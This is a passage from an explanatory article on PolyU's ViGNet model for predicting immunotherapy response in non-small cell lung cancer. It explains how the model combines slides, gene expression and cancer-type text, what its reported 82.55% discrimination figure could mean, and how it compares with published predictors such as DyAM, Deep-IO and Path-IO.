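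Developers often display the weights as a heat map over the slide. PolyU mentions "qualitative" evaluations of ViGNet, which might include such maps. A heat map shows which patches contributed most to the average, but it can't show that the cells in them caused the response. Researchers can, however, check what the patches contain. In the thymus tumour study, researchers used a second network to find and classify the cell nuclei in the most heavily weighted regions.

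If PolyU's "Deep Feature" QR code does carry features, they are probably pooled. A pooled list of 1,024 numbers takes up about 4 kilobytes and would fit in two QR codes, while the features of all the patches would need tens of thousands of codes. A hospital that scanned pooled features would also need the slide to make a heat map or look at the patches behind the prediction.

### The gene-driven encoder

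A gene expression profile can contain measurements for about 20,000 genes, but immunotherapy studies often have only a few hundred patients. Even if no gene had anything to do with response, about 1,000 would appear related to it at the usual 5% significance level. A network that can freely use all 20,000 will learn patterns that do not exist in other patients.

Most gene encoders deal with this by using what biologists already know. One example is COMPASS, which predicts response to checkpoint inhibitors from gene expression alone. According to Consultant360, a medical news site, it condenses the activity of 15,672 genes into 132 signatures, groups of genes that relate to things like types of immune cell. It then describes each tumour with 43 broader concepts, which a doctor can read more easily than a list of unnamed features.

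COMPASS also learned from patients who had not received immunotherapy. Its developers first trained it on 10,184 tumours of 33 types, without any information about response, and then on treated patients. In the first stage, the network learns which genes tend to be active together, so it has less to learn from the much smaller group of treated patients.

ViGNet's encoder may do something similar, but "gene-driven" is an odd name for a part that only compresses gene data. The name could also mean that the gene data drive the analysis of the image.

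How much gene expression can add depends on how much of it the slide already shows. Patkar, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a network called HistoTME to predict 30 gene signatures, each typical of a type of cell, from NSCLC slides alone. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.5 with the measured values, so the slides accounted for about a quarter of the variation (0.5 squared). Some of the rest is measurement error, but the gene profile could still add plenty of new information.

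This partial overlap also offers a way to use a model like ViGNet for the many patients who have no gene profile. *Generating crossmodal gene expression from cancer histopathology improves multimodal AI predictions* (2025) proposes generating a profile from the slide image and giving the model both. The generated profile can help because the generator has learned from other patients how the appearance of tissue relates to gene activity, though it can't reveal anything about the patient that isn't in the slide. PolyU mentions no such feature in ViGNet.

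### How genes can steer attention

In ordinary attention pooling, the score of a patch depends only on the patch. *Multimodal co-attention transformer for survival prediction in gigapixel whole slide images* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which the patient's genes also influence the score. The model sorts genes into six groups by function, such as genes that suppress tumours, and uses each group to produce a separate set of weights for the patches.

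The gene encoder produces a list of numbers called a query, *q*, which is as long as the list of features for a patch. The score is then the sum of the products of matching numbers:

score = *q*₁*h*₁ + *q*₂*h*₂ + …

Models usually adjust the features before this step and divide the score by the square root of the list's length to keep the scores from growing too large, but the example leaves out both.

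If the activity of a patient's T-cell genes produces the query (4, 0), the network searches the same three patches for immune cells. Patch A scores 4 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.2 = 3.6, and patches B and C score 1.6 and 0.4. Softmax converts these scores to weights of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, and the slide's value for immune cells is 0.81. If a different gene profile produced the query (0, 4), the network would search for dead tissue instead. Patch C would get most of the weight, and the slide's value for immune cells would fall to 0.20.

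The gene profile usually comes from a ground-up piece of tissue, so it can show that T-cell genes are active but not where the T cells are. The slide can show their location. *An interpretable multi‐task whole‐slide histopathology AI model* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also connects attention over NSCLC slides with gene activity, which suggests that linking the two can help explain a prediction as well as make one.

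But in the example, the slide's value for immune cells fell from 0.81 to 0.20 even though the slide did not change. An error in the gene data would therefore also distort what the model extracts from the image, whereas a model that analysed the two separately would still have one correct input. The same distortion could occur if the slide and the gene profile came from different parts of the tumour, because the query might then direct the network to look for T cells that are abundant in one part and absent from the other.

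### The cancer-type text

The text is probably the smallest of the three inputs. If it gives the NSCLC subtype, it has only a few likely values, such as "adenocarcinoma" or "squamous cell carcinoma". If it said only "non-small cell lung cancer", it would be the same for every patient and could not help distinguish them.

The subtype can still be useful because the same feature may mean different things in different subtypes. For example, *STK11* mutations are much more common in adenocarcinoma. COMPASS also takes the cancer type as input, in the form of a "token", a list of numbers that represents one label. The cancer type matters more for COMPASS than for ViGNet because COMPASS covers many kinds of cancer.

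Writing the label as text makes more sense if ViGNet uses a network trained to match images with words. One such network, CONCH, was released in 2024 and trained on more than a million pairs of pathology images and captions. It gives the words "lung adenocarcinoma" features similar to those of an image of that cancer. If ViGNet uses a network like this, the text could act as a query for the slide, as the genes do. Without such a network, a simple code for each subtype would provide the same information.

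A pathologist normally determines the subtype from a slide and, if necessary, extra stains. The text may therefore repeat information that the visual encoder could extract from the slide, but including it means the network does not have to learn to identify the subtype from limited data.

### Combining the inputs

The simplest form of fusion joins the lists end to end, so 512 slide features, 256 gene features and 32 text features become one list of 800. If the classifier then only adds up the features with fixed weights, immune cells on the slide raise the score by the same amount whatever the gene features are.

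This may be wrong for immunotherapy. T cells inside a tumour might help much more if the genes show they are active rather than exhausted. A model can capture this by multiplying features from the two lists. If the slide value for T cells is 0.8, the product is 0.72 when the gene value for active T cells is 0.9, but only 0.08 when it is 0.1. But multiplying every slide feature by every gene feature would produce 512 × 256 = 131,072 products, and with few patients, many would appear useful by chance.

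Attention is a compromise that lets the inputs affect one another without calculating every product separately. *Cross-modality Attention-based Multimodal Fusion for Non-small Cell Lung Cancer (NSCLC) Patient Survival* (2023) uses it to weight each kind of data. "Relation Fusion" in ViGNet's name suggests that it also models relationships between its inputs, and Chan says the system identifies "subtle yet crucial pathological connections across multimodal data". "Global" could refer to the whole slide, as opposed to single patches, or to the gene and text data, which describe the tumour as a whole.

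### The prediction and the training loss

The classifier turns the combined features into a single number, *z*, by multiplying each feature by a learned weight and adding up the results. A standard formula converts *z* into a probability of response:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*z*))

A *z* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a *z* of 1 gives 73%. The developers must choose a cut-off to classify patients as likely responders or non-responders. PolyU does not publish the cut-off or say whether "response" means tumour shrinkage or a set time without progression.

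Training requires a measure of the network's error, called the loss. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is usually cross-entropy, which is −ln(*p*) for a patient who responded and −ln(1 − *p*) for one who did not, where *p* is the predicted probability of response. The loss is 0.22 if the network gives a responder a probability of 80%, and 2.30 if it gives 10%, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. The software calculates how each number in the network affects the average loss, changes all of them slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. This can improve the patch scores, the gene queries and the final weights together.

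Only about 20–30% of patients respond, so a network can achieve a fairly low loss by predicting a low probability for everyone. Developers often correct for this by giving responders more weight, which can help the network learn what responders have in common but also changes the meaning of its output. For example, if 25% of patients respond and the network has learned nothing useful, predicting 25% for everyone minimizes the ordinary loss. If each responder counts three times, predicting 50% for everyone minimizes the loss instead. A doctor who took that number literally would think the drug was twice as likely to work as it is. Developers can correct the probabilities afterwards, but a hospital would need to know whether they had.

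### Data that ViGNet does not appear to use

PolyU says that ViGNet combines slide features with "clinical data, including gene expression profiles and cancer-type text". ViGNet may also use other clinical data, such as the patient's age, but PolyU doesn't name any.

The most surprising omission is PD-L1, the marker doctors already use. Ordinary stained slides do not show the protein directly, but a gene expression profile normally includes *CD274*, the gene for PD-L1, so ViGNet may have some indirect information about it. The gene's activity is an imperfect substitute because the profile averages over the whole sample, while a pathologist counts only tumour cells with the protein on their surface. A hospital that had already measured PD-L1 would have to weigh that result against ViGNet's prediction without knowing how much information the two shared.

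ViGNet does not use CT scans either, although Chan co-authored a study on predicting response from them, which used scans from 319 patients with NSCLC who received immunotherapy (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023). PolyU could run a similar model alongside ViGNet in its platform, but it would need a rule for combining the predictions when the two models disagreed. The developers would have to test that rule on patients who had both a scan and a slide.

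PolyU also doesn't list symptoms, blood tests or repeated measurements among ViGNet's inputs. If a patient used the app to report worsening breathlessness, or a new scan showed that the tumour had grown, ViGNet's prediction would not change until the next biopsy. The paper therefore can't support PolyU's claim that the twin responds to changes in a patient's condition "in real time". The platform would need another model to do that, and PolyU has not described one.

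## What the 82.55% figure means

PolyU reports "82.55% discrimination performance" for ViGNet in predicting response to immunotherapy, but does not name the measure. HospiMedica's *AI Digital Twin Platform Supports Personalized Cancer Treatment Decisions* (2026) repeats the figure without naming the measure either. "Discrimination" usually means a model's ability to tell responders from non-responders, and its standard measure is the AUC, so the figure is probably an AUC of 0.8255. It could also be accuracy, the share of patients that the model classifies correctly.

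Most other details of the test are missing too. PolyU does not give:

- the number of patients and hospitals, or the source of the data
- the definition of response
- how the team divided patients between training and testing
- the baseline models that ViGNet outperformed, or their scores
- results for ViGNet with some of its parts removed
- a confidence interval
- any test at a hospital that supplied no training data

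A hospital considering ViGNet would need to get these from the paper or the team. Even without them, an example with hypothetical patients can show what a figure of this size would mean.

### AUC or accuracy?

If the figure is an AUC, ViGNet scores a randomly chosen responder higher than a randomly chosen non-responder 82.55% of the time, which is different from classifying 82.55% of patients correctly.

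Suppose a model scores five patients. The two responders get 0.7 and 0.4, and the three non-responders get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a responder with a non-responder, and the responder has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. To classify the patients, the developers have to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies three of the five patients correctly (60%). With a cut-off of 0.35, it classifies four correctly (80%). The AUC is 0.83 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores.

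Accuracy also depends on how many patients respond. *Deep Learning Model for Predicting Immunotherapy Response* puts the response rate in advanced NSCLC at 25–30%. If it is 25%, a model that predicts "no response" for everyone is 75% accurate but useless. In 400 patients, 82.55% accuracy would mean about 330 correct predictions, compared with 300 for that model. A model could reach 330 by recognising 290 of the 300 non-responders but only 40 of the 100 responders, so it would miss most of the patients whom the drug helps.

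If half of the test patients were responders, though, an accuracy of 82.55% would be excellent. Guessing would then be right only 50% of the time, and a model that was equally accurate for responders and non-responders would have an AUC of about 0.91. So if the figure is accuracy, ViGNet could be better or worse than a model with an AUC of 0.8255.

### What a result would mean for a patient

If the figure is an AUC, the model could correctly identify about 75% of the patients who would respond to a checkpoint inhibitor (its sensitivity) and about 75% of those who would not (its specificity). This assumes that the scores of responders and non-responders follow bell curves of equal width. In an illustrative group of 400 patients with 100 responders, the model would correctly identify about 75 responders and 225 of the 300 non-responders.

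| | Would respond | Would not respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as responder | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Flagged as non-responder | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| **Total** | **100** | **300** | **400** |

A positive result is right for 75 of 150 patients (50%, the positive predictive value), and a negative result is right for 225 of 250 (90%, the negative predictive value). The model's accuracy is 75%, the same as the useless model's, but it does provide information because it divides patients who each had a 25% chance of responding into one group with a 50% chance and another with a 10% chance.

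A negative result raises the chance that a patient won't respond from 75% to 90%, which may not be enough to justify withholding the drug. If doctors withheld it from everyone flagged as a non-responder, they would spare 225 patients a drug that would not have shrunk their tumours, but 25 patients, a quarter of all responders, would miss a treatment that would have worked.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what else doctors can offer. A patient with no other good option might reasonably take a drug with a 10% chance of working. Some of the 225 might also have benefited, because many definitions of response exclude patients whose tumours stop growing without shrinking. A negative result on its own is a poor reason to refuse the drug, but it could be a reason to add chemotherapy or to schedule the first scan earlier.

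The predictive values also change with the response rate, even if sensitivity and specificity stay at 75%. In the trial that enrolled only patients with PD-L1 scores of 50% or above, about 45% responded to pembrolizumab. In a group like that, a negative result, meaning a prediction that the patient won't respond, would be right only 79% of the time. In a group with a 10% response rate, a negative result would be right 96% of the time, but a positive one only 25%.

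Doctors who want to miss fewer responders can lower the cut-off. Under the same assumptions, the model could reach a sensitivity of 95%, but its specificity would fall to about 38%. It would then flag 120 of the 400 patients as non-responders, five of them wrongly. Far fewer patients would be denied a useful drug than at the higher cut-off, but the number spared a useless one would fall from 225 to 115. Which cut-off is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the AUC does not measure that.

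### Net benefit

Decision-curve analysis takes the two kinds of mistake into account. It starts with *p*, the lowest probability of response at which a doctor and patient would choose the drug. If *p* is 25%, they consider missing one responder as bad as treating three non-responders. If *p* is 10%, they consider it as bad as treating nine. The net benefit of a strategy is:

net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

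TP (true positives) is the number of responders who get the drug, FP (false positives) is the number of non-responders who get it, and *N* is the total number of patients. In the example with 75% sensitivity and specificity and a *p* of 0.25, the model's net benefit is:

75/400 − (75/400) × 0.25/0.75 = 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125

This is as good as treating 50 of the 400 patients, all of them responders. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 100/400 − (300/400) × 0.25/0.75 = 0. Treating nobody also has a net benefit of 0, whatever *p* is.

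| Strategy | *p* = 10% | *p* = 25% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.167 | 0 | −0.500 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Model, 95% sensitivity and 38% specificity | 0.186 | 0.083 | −0.225 |

With the first cut-off, the model is useful only if *p* is between 10% and 50%. Below 10%, even patients with a negative result are likely enough to respond that it is better to treat everyone. Above 50%, even a positive result does not justify treatment. The lower cut-off does better than the first when *p* is 10% and worse when it is 25%.

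A decision curve plots the net benefit of each strategy against *p*, so doctors can look up the *p* that matches their judgment. A low *p* seems reasonable for a drug that lets some patients with advanced cancer live for years, particularly if the alternatives are poor. At a low *p*, ViGNet would have to beat a policy of treating everyone, which is harder than beating another neural network. PolyU says Chan's earlier algorithm displays decision curves, but does not mention any for ViGNet.

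Net benefit, as calculated here, gives every response equal value and does not include how patients would do on another treatment. It can show whether a model helps select likely responders, but not whether the drug is the best choice for them.

### Calibration

A doctor can usefully compare a prediction with *p* only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities closely match how often patients respond. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of responding, about 30 of them will respond.

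A model can have a high AUC and poor calibration. If the model in the five-patient example halved all its scores, the responders would get 0.35 and 0.2 and the non-responders 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1. The order would not change, so the AUC would still be 0.83. But doctors who offered the drug to everyone with a predicted probability of at least 25% would treat two patients instead of four.

To check calibration, researchers can group patients by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with the share who responded. This takes a lot of patients. If 20 patients each have a 40% chance of responding, 4 to 12 of them could easily respond, so the observed rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60% even though the predictions were exactly right.

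If a model overestimates response because each responder was counted three times in training, dividing its predicted odds by three corrects the error. A prediction of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, becomes 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. But a hospital whose patients respond more or less often than those in the training data would need results from its own patients to find the right correction.

PolyU does not mention calibration, so it is unclear whether doctors could take ViGNet's probabilities literally.

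### How sample size limits the figure

PolyU gives the result to two decimal places, which makes it look very precise. The real precision depends mainly on how many responders and non-responders were in the test. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, gave a widely used formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUC:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*R* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*S* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] ÷ (*R* × *S*)

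*A* is the AUC, *R* is the number of responders and *S* is the number of non-responders. *Q*₁ is *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ is 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). The 95% confidence interval is about the AUC ± 1.96 standard errors. The table uses an AUC of 0.8255 and a 25% response rate. The numbers of patients are hypothetical because the size of ViGNet's test set is not public.

| Patients in the test | Responders | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
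|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.79 to 0.86 |

Small tests are common in this field. The three NSCLC groups in *Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology* (2025) had 34, 148 and 275 patients. If ViGNet were tested on 100 patients, the interval for its AUC would include 0.73, the AUC for PD-L1 alone in the 2022 study of 247 patients. The test therefore could not show that ViGNet is better than the marker doctors already use.

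If the figure is accuracy, its decimals imply a minimum size for the test. The number of correct predictions must be a whole number, and no group smaller than 149 patients can produce an accuracy that rounds to 82.55%. With 149 patients, the model would have predicted 123 correctly, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to 88%. If 25% of patients responded, predicting "no response" for everyone would be 75% accurate, which is barely below the lower end of that interval. The minimum does not hold if the team averaged several tests, as researchers often do when they have few patients.

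Confidence intervals also assume that the developers did not use the test results to choose the model. Suppose they train five versions of a network, each with a true AUC of 0.75, and report the one that does best on 100 test patients. If the versions' random errors were independent, the best one would score about 0.82 on average. In practice, all five would be tested on the same patients, so their errors would partly overlap and the inflation would be smaller. There is no evidence that PolyU's team chose its model this way. The usual way to prevent this inflation is to choose the model using one group of patients and then test it once on another.

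### Which patients, and compared with what?

The definition of response can change a model's score even when the patients are the same. *AI-enabled virtual spatial proteomics from histopathology for interpretable biomarker discovery* and *Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology* each studied 148 NSCLC patients from Stanford, probably the same people. The first defined response as tumour shrinkage, while the second defined durable response in patients with advanced disease as at least six months without progression. A patient whose tumour stayed the same size for eight months would be a non-responder in the first study and a responder in the second. A patient whose tumour shrank but grew again after four months would be classified the opposite way.

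The patients' other treatments also matter. The first of these studies included patients who received chemotherapy alongside a checkpoint inhibitor. When a tumour shrinks on both, it is unclear which drug was responsible, so a model trained on such patients may partly learn to predict response to chemotherapy. *Deep Learning Model for Predicting Immunotherapy Response* avoided this problem because its 958 patients received only a checkpoint inhibitor. PolyU does not say which treatments the patients in ViGNet's test received.

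ViGNet's test patients probably all had a gene expression profile, because the model uses one as an input. Most patients in ordinary care don't have one, so the test group may have come from research hospitals and been younger or fitter than typical patients, a difference that even a large test would not correct for.

The figure also depends on how the team divided the data. If patches from one patient's slide appeared in both the training and test data, the network could recognise the patient's tissue instead of predicting the response. Keeping all of a patient's data in one group prevents this. But if both groups came from the same hospitals, the network could still rely on features specific to those hospitals, such as the colour of a laboratory's stain or its method of measuring gene activity.

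The best check for this is external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The 958-patient study included such a test. The title of *Transcriptomic Models for Immunotherapy Response Prediction Show Limited Cross-cohort Generalisability* (2026) suggests that external validation is especially important for models that use gene expression. If ViGNet's 82.55% comes from the hospitals that supplied its training data, the figure is likely to be lower at a new hospital, but only testing it there can show how much lower.

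PolyU says ViGNet "outperformed baseline approaches", but those baselines could be anything from older neural networks to PD-L1. Beating another network would show the design is good. For a doctor, the more important comparison is with PD-L1 in the same patients, and with PD-L1 and ViGNet combined. The difference would need its own confidence interval, because a lead of two or three points in a small test could easily be due to chance.

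Results for ViGNet with parts removed would be just as useful to a hospital. If it did almost as well without the gene profile, hospitals could use it with only the slides they already make. If it did much worse, they would have to pay for a gene test for every patient and find enough tissue for it, which can be difficult when the only sample is a small needle biopsy.

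## How ViGNet compares with other predictors of immunotherapy response

Several research groups have built models that predict how patients with NSCLC will do on checkpoint inhibitors. The main ones reach AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.81 on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. If ViGNet's 82.55% is an AUC, it is slightly above that range. Scores tend to drop at new hospitals, and one slide-based model's AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.66.

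### The main models

An early example is *Multimodal integration of radiology, pathology and genomics for prediction of response* (Vanguri, Luo and colleagues, 2022), from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It used CT scans, slides and genomic data from 247 patients, a quarter of whom responded, as judged by tumour shrinkage. The network, DyAM, calculates a separate risk score from each kind of data, weights each score for the individual patient, and adds them up. If a patient has no usable scan, the scan gets a weight of zero. This matters because only 187 patients had tumours that radiologists could outline on a scan, and only 105 had a slide with enough PD-L1 staining to analyse.

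DyAM reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for PD-L1 and 0.61 for tumour mutational burden. Like ViGNet, it used slides and genomic data, but its slides were stained for PD-L1 rather than with the usual dyes, and its genomic data were DNA mutations rather than gene activity.

Captier, Lerousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of clinical, pathological, radiological, and transcriptomic data improves prediction*, used a mix of data closer to ViGNet's. They collected clinical records, PET/CT scans, ordinary slides and gene expression profiles from 317 patients at the Institut Curie in France. (PET/CT adds a map of how much sugar each tissue takes up, which is usually high in tumours.) All the patients received pembrolizumab as part of their first treatment, 196 of them with chemotherapy. The team predicted survival and progression rather than tumour shrinkage, and tried every combination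 of the four kinds of data. The best AUC for predicting death within a year was 0.81. The team calculated its scores on only the 80 patients who had all four kinds of data.

Both studies used cross-validation. The researchers split the patients into ten groups, trained the model on nine, made predictions for the tenth, and repeated this until every patient had a prediction. This is a fair way to use a small number of patients, but they all come from one hospital.

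Deep-IO, the model in *Deep Learning Model for Predicting Immunotherapy Response*, needs only one routine slide. It scores each image tile between 0 and 1 and averages those scores, without attention weights, to get the patient's score. Its developers trained it on 521 patients from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and tested it on another 93 from Boston and 344 from Rome, Amsterdam and London. Its AUC for predicting tumour shrinkage was 0.75 in Boston and 0.66 in Europe.

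HistoTME predicts response from the gene signatures it estimates from a slide. *Predicting the tumor microenvironment composition and immunotherapy response* reports an AUC of 0.75 for patients on their first treatment, using an outside group of 652 patients. The 95% confidence interval is 0.61 to 0.88, which is far too wide for a test on 652 people. If a quarter of the patients responded, a test on about 80 would give an interval of that width.

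Path-IO, from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, looks for "niches" in a slide, meaning characteristic arrangements of tumour and surrounding tissue. According to the American Association for Cancer Research's *A Deep Learning Pathomics Platform May Help Predict Response to Immunotherapy* (2026), the researchers studied 797 of the centre's own patients and 280 from elsewhere, including patients from a phase III trial. Path-IO predicts survival and time to progression, so its score is a concordance index, or C-index. For survival, this is the probability that, of two patients, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died first. The C-index uses the same scale as the AUC. Path-IO's C-index for survival was 0.69 in the discovery group and 0.63 in the test group.

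COMPASS is a gene expression model that is not specific to lung cancer. Zitnik Lab's *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Nature Medicine* (2026) calls it a "pan-cancer foundation model". In tests described in a 2025 preprint of the work, COMPASS did better than 22 other methods across 16 groups of patients with seven kinds of cancer. An average over seven cancers gives little information about how well the model works in NSCLC.

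| Model | Data | Patients | Outcome | Where tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyAM, by Vanguri and colleagues | CT, PD-L1 slides, DNA mutations | 247 | Tumour shrinkage | Same hospital | AUC 0.80 |
| Averaged model, by Captier and colleagues | Records, PET/CT, gene expression | 317, of whom 77 scored | Death within a year | Same hospital | AUC 0.81 |
| Averaged model, by Captier and colleagues | Records, slides, gene expression | 317, of whom 75 scored | Progression within six months | Same hospital | AUC 0.67 |
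| Deep-IO | One slide | 958 | Tumour shrinkage | Same hospital; three others | AUC 0.75; 0.66 |
| HistoTME | One slide | 652 in the outside group | Response to first treatment | Outside group | AUC 0.75 |
| Path-IO | One slide | 797 and 280 | Survival | Discovery group; test group | C-index 0.69; 0.63 |
| COMPASS | Gene expression | 16 groups, seven cancers | Response | Several groups | No NSCLC score given here |
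| ViGNet | Slides, gene expression, cancer type | Not public | "Response", not defined | Not public | 0.8255, if an AUC |

### Why the scores do not form a ranking

The French results show how much AUC depends on the outcome being predicted. With the same hospital, the same kinds of data and the same method of averaging predictions, the best AUC was 0.81 for death within a year but only 0.67 for progression within six months. That difference is larger than the gap between most of the models in the table.

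Death within a year may be easier to predict because it depends heavily on how ill a patient already is. Captier and colleagues' clinical models relied on signs such as low levels of albumin, a blood protein that often falls in severe illness, and their scan models relied mainly on total tumour volume. Like *KEAP1* mutations, such signs may identify patients who would do badly on any treatment. Captier and colleagues could not check this because all their patients received immunotherapy.

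The patients differed too. In New York, 68% had already had at least one other treatment, and nobody received chemotherapy at the same time as the checkpoint inhibitor. In the French study, the checkpoint inhibitor was everyone's first treatment, and most also had chemotherapy. This matters because 38% of the European patients in the Deep-IO data responded when the drug was their first treatment, but only 19% when it came later.

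A better comparison is how much each model improved on PD-L1 in the same patients, since nearly every hospital measures PD-L1. DyAM beat it by 7 points (0.80 against 0.73). Deep-IO did not beat it in Europe, where PD-L1 scored 0.67. For survival, Path-IO beat it by 11 points in the discovery group and 13 in the test group, but mostly because PD-L1 predicted survival poorly, with a C-index of 0.58 in one group and 0.50 in the other.

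Even this comparison can mislead if doctors have already used PD-L1 to choose the treatment. At the Institut Curie, 94% of the patients on pembrolizumab alone had a PD-L1 score of at least 50%, while every patient who tested negative also received chemotherapy. If the chemotherapy helped those patients, it would have reduced the difference between them and the others. PD-L1's C-index of 0.54 in that study may therefore understate how useful it is.

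### How much does combining data help?

In the two studies that compared them most directly, the best combination of data types had an AUC about 0.06 to 0.07 higher than the best single type. In Vanguri and colleagues' study, the AUC rose from 0.73 with PD-L1 alone to 0.80 with the combination. In Captier and colleagues' study, gene expression was the best single predictor of death within a year, with an AUC of 0.75, and adding clinical records and scans raised this to 0.81. For progression within six months, the AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.67.

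These gains are plausible but uncertain. The confidence intervals in the New York study overlap (0.74 to 0.86 for the combination and 0.65 to 0.81 for PD-L1). Captier and colleagues' combined model predicted death within a year significantly better than clinical data, scans or slides alone, but they do not report a significant improvement over gene expression alone. They report a combined AUC of 0.81 ± 0.03, where the 0.03 measures only how much the score changed when they split the patients differently. The uncertainty from having just 77 patients is larger. If 25 of them had died within the year, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.70 to 0.92.

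Captier and colleagues also tried 11 combinations of data with several methods, and the best of many attempts tends to be partly lucky. But when they averaged over all combinations, the score rose with the number of data types for nearly every method, which luck can't easily explain.

In 20 of the 77 patients, the prediction from gene expression alone differed from the one that combined it with records and scans. The combined prediction was right in 14 of those cases and gene expression alone in 6, so adding records and scans corrected a net eight predictions.

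The extra data seem to help most in identifying the patients at highest risk. Captier and colleagues divided a larger group of 265 patients into quarters by predicted risk. When the model used only clinical data, 40% of the patients it placed in the highest-risk quarter died within a year. When it also used slides and gene expression, 52% did. In the lowest-risk quarter, the figure was 14% for both models. The additional tests might therefore help a doctor find patients who need closer follow-up, but they would not have helped find patients likely to do well.

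More data can also make predictions worse. When Vanguri and colleagues combined PD-L1 with scans, the AUC was 0.68, below the 0.73 for PD-L1 alone, although not every patient had usable data of both kinds. Combining PD-L1 with mutations gave 0.72. All three together did better than any pair, but simply averaging the separate predictions lowered the AUC to 0.72. In this study, DyAM's patient-specific weights therefore accounted for all of the improvement over PD-L1 alone.

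The French team reached a different conclusion about weights when they built their own version of DyAM. Plain averaging often did as well or better, which they attribute to its ability to cope with missing data. The review *A new era of precision diagnosis and treatment for lung cancer* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual case for more complex methods, that averaging can miss interactions between kinds of data. Both points may be right, because with a few hundred patients a network may not be able to learn such interactions reliably even if they exist. Comparing ViGNet with plain averaging would be an obvious test of its "relation fusion".

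Path-IO had the largest reported gain. Adding scans and clinical data to the slide raised its C-index from 0.63 to 0.75 for survival and from 0.58 to 0.70 for time to progression, but AACR gives no result for scans and clinical data without the slide. In the French study, clinical data alone reached a C-index of 0.67 for survival, so much of Path-IO's improvement could come from information already in the patient's record.

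The same problem affects many claims about combined models. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Study supports radiomics in predicting immunotherapy effectiveness in advanced NSCLC* describes a study of 375 patients at one centre in which CT scans and health records together outperformed PD-L1. Outperforming PD-L1 shows that a model is useful, but to show that combining the data helps, the model must also outperform each type of data used alone.

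Only one of these studies gives an AUC for a combination at hospitals that supplied no training data. In Europe, Deep-IO scored 0.66, PD-L1 0.67 and the two together 0.70. The combination separated patients at the extremes, despite adding only 0.03 to the AUC of PD-L1 alone. Of those high on both measures, 51% responded, compared with 9% of those low on both.

### What happens at other hospitals

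Deep-IO's AUC was 0.09 lower in Europe than in Boston. It was 0.68 in Rome, 0.65 in London and 0.57 in Amsterdam, where the confidence interval (0.44 to 0.70) included 0.5, the value expected by chance. Some of the difference between Boston and Europe may be due to chance, because the Boston test had only 93 patients and a confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.85. The European figure is more reliable and more relevant to a hospital considering such a model.

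With the same cut-off of 0.5, Deep-IO recognised 14 of the 24 responders in Boston (58%) but only 28 of the 96 in Europe (29%). The developers described its performance in Europe as comparable, but its accuracy did not reflect this drop, at 70% in Boston and 71% in Europe. Predicting "no response" for every European patient would have been slightly more accurate (72%).

The main cause was a shift in the scores. Deep-IO flagged 34% of the Boston patients as responders but only 17% of the Europeans, although response rates were similar in both places. The flagged patients also responded at similar rates (44% in Boston and 47% in Europe). At another cut-off, the model found 66% of the European responders and correctly classified 64% of the non-responders. A hospital could adjust the cut-off this way, but it would first need results from a good number of its own patients.

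Path-IO's C-index fell by six points for survival and seven for progression between its discovery and test groups. AACR does not say whether the test group consisted of the patients from other hospitals. PD-L1's C-index also fell, by eight points for survival and six for progression. PD-L1 was not trained on the discovery group, so it could not have been overfitted to those patients. Its fall suggests that outcomes in the test group were harder to predict with any marker, and that Path-IO's drop was not entirely due to flaws in the model.

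There is much less evidence on how well combined models work on new patients. Vanguri and colleagues tested their scan and slide measurements separately on about 50 further patients each. The scores held up, but these patients came from the same hospital, and the team never tested the full combination on new patients. Captier and colleagues had no outside group. Such a group is hard to find because another hospital must have run the same tests, in a similar way, on patients whose outcomes are known.

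AI models for lung cancer often lack external validation. Liu and colleagues list 41 models for tasks ranging from screening to treatment, of which 22 had some external validation. If ViGNet's score fell nine points, as Deep-IO's did, it would drop from about 0.83 to about 0.74, roughly PD-L1's score in New York.

### A routine slide or a gene test?

The best argument for slide-only models is that hospitals already have the slides. Even at the Institut Curie, a specialist cancer centre, researchers obtained slides for 236 of the 317 patients but gene expression profiles for only 134. The profiling relied on tissue left over from biopsies, which was often too scarce or too degraded. A model that needs both slides and profiles would have been unusable for more than half of the patients. Rukhmini Bandyopadhyay, who presented Path-IO, argues that a slide-based tool could fit into hospitals' existing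 work without significant expense.

Researchers can also train slide models on more patients. Deep-IO's developers used 521, more than twice the number in the whole New York study. Most patients also have a PD-L1 slide, so researchers can try to extract more information from it than the PD-L1 percentage. Peroz, Roussot and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based assessment of PD-L1 expression in NSCLC predicts outcome*, trained a model on such slides from 182 patients and tested it on 108 patients from a French hospital.

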